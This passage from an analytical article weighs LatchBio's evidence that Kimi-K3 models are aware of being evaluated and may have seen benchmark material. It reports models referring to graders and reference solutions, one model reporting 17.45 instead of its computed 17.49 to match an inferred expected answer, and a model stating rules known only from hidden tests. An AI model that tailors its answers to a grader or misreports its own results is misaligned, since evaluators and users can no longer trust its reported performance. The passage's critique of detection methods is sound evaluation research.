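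That gap alone could easily reflect specialisation in coding. LatchBio also makes the companion benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that they measure something other benchmarks don't. Its stronger evidence is that Kimi-K3 referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of 2,544 records of its work. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

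To check whether its own wording had caused evaluation awareness, LatchBio compared two versions of a set of biosecurity tasks, one that mentioned evaluation and one that didn't. Kimi-K3 showed signs of evaluation awareness in 26% of runs with the mentions and 29% without them. In one biology task, the model calculated 17.49 but reported 17.45, which fit the answer it had inferred the test's designer wanted.

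These counts come from a keyword search. LatchBio regards them as a lower bound because a model can reason about a grader without using the searched phrases. But some of those phrases, such as "required fields" or "placeholder value", could appear in ordinary work. LatchBio also acknowledges that other models may be just as aware of evaluation but less explicit about it.

Runs that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower and used about four times as many tokens. LatchBio takes this as a sign that its benchmarks resist gaming. Difficult questions may instead cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, and longer reasoning offers more chances to mention a grader. Adjusting for length, as LatchBio did when comparing models, does not rule this out.

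Altering familiar coding tasks is a more direct test, because the skill stays the same. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated such a test on a later model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, using 89 tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The similar drops could mean that both models had overfitted to the original tasks or that the changes made the tasks harder. Testing a model known to have had no exposure to the originals would help separate these explanations.

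The researchers also checked whether models stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. An automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated at least one such rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi-K3. When asked to list its instructions for a composition exercise in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task specified none. Some of these rules might be good guesses, since vocal ranges follow musical conventions. The researchers could test this by changing a hidden rule to something unconventional and checking whether the model still follows the old one.
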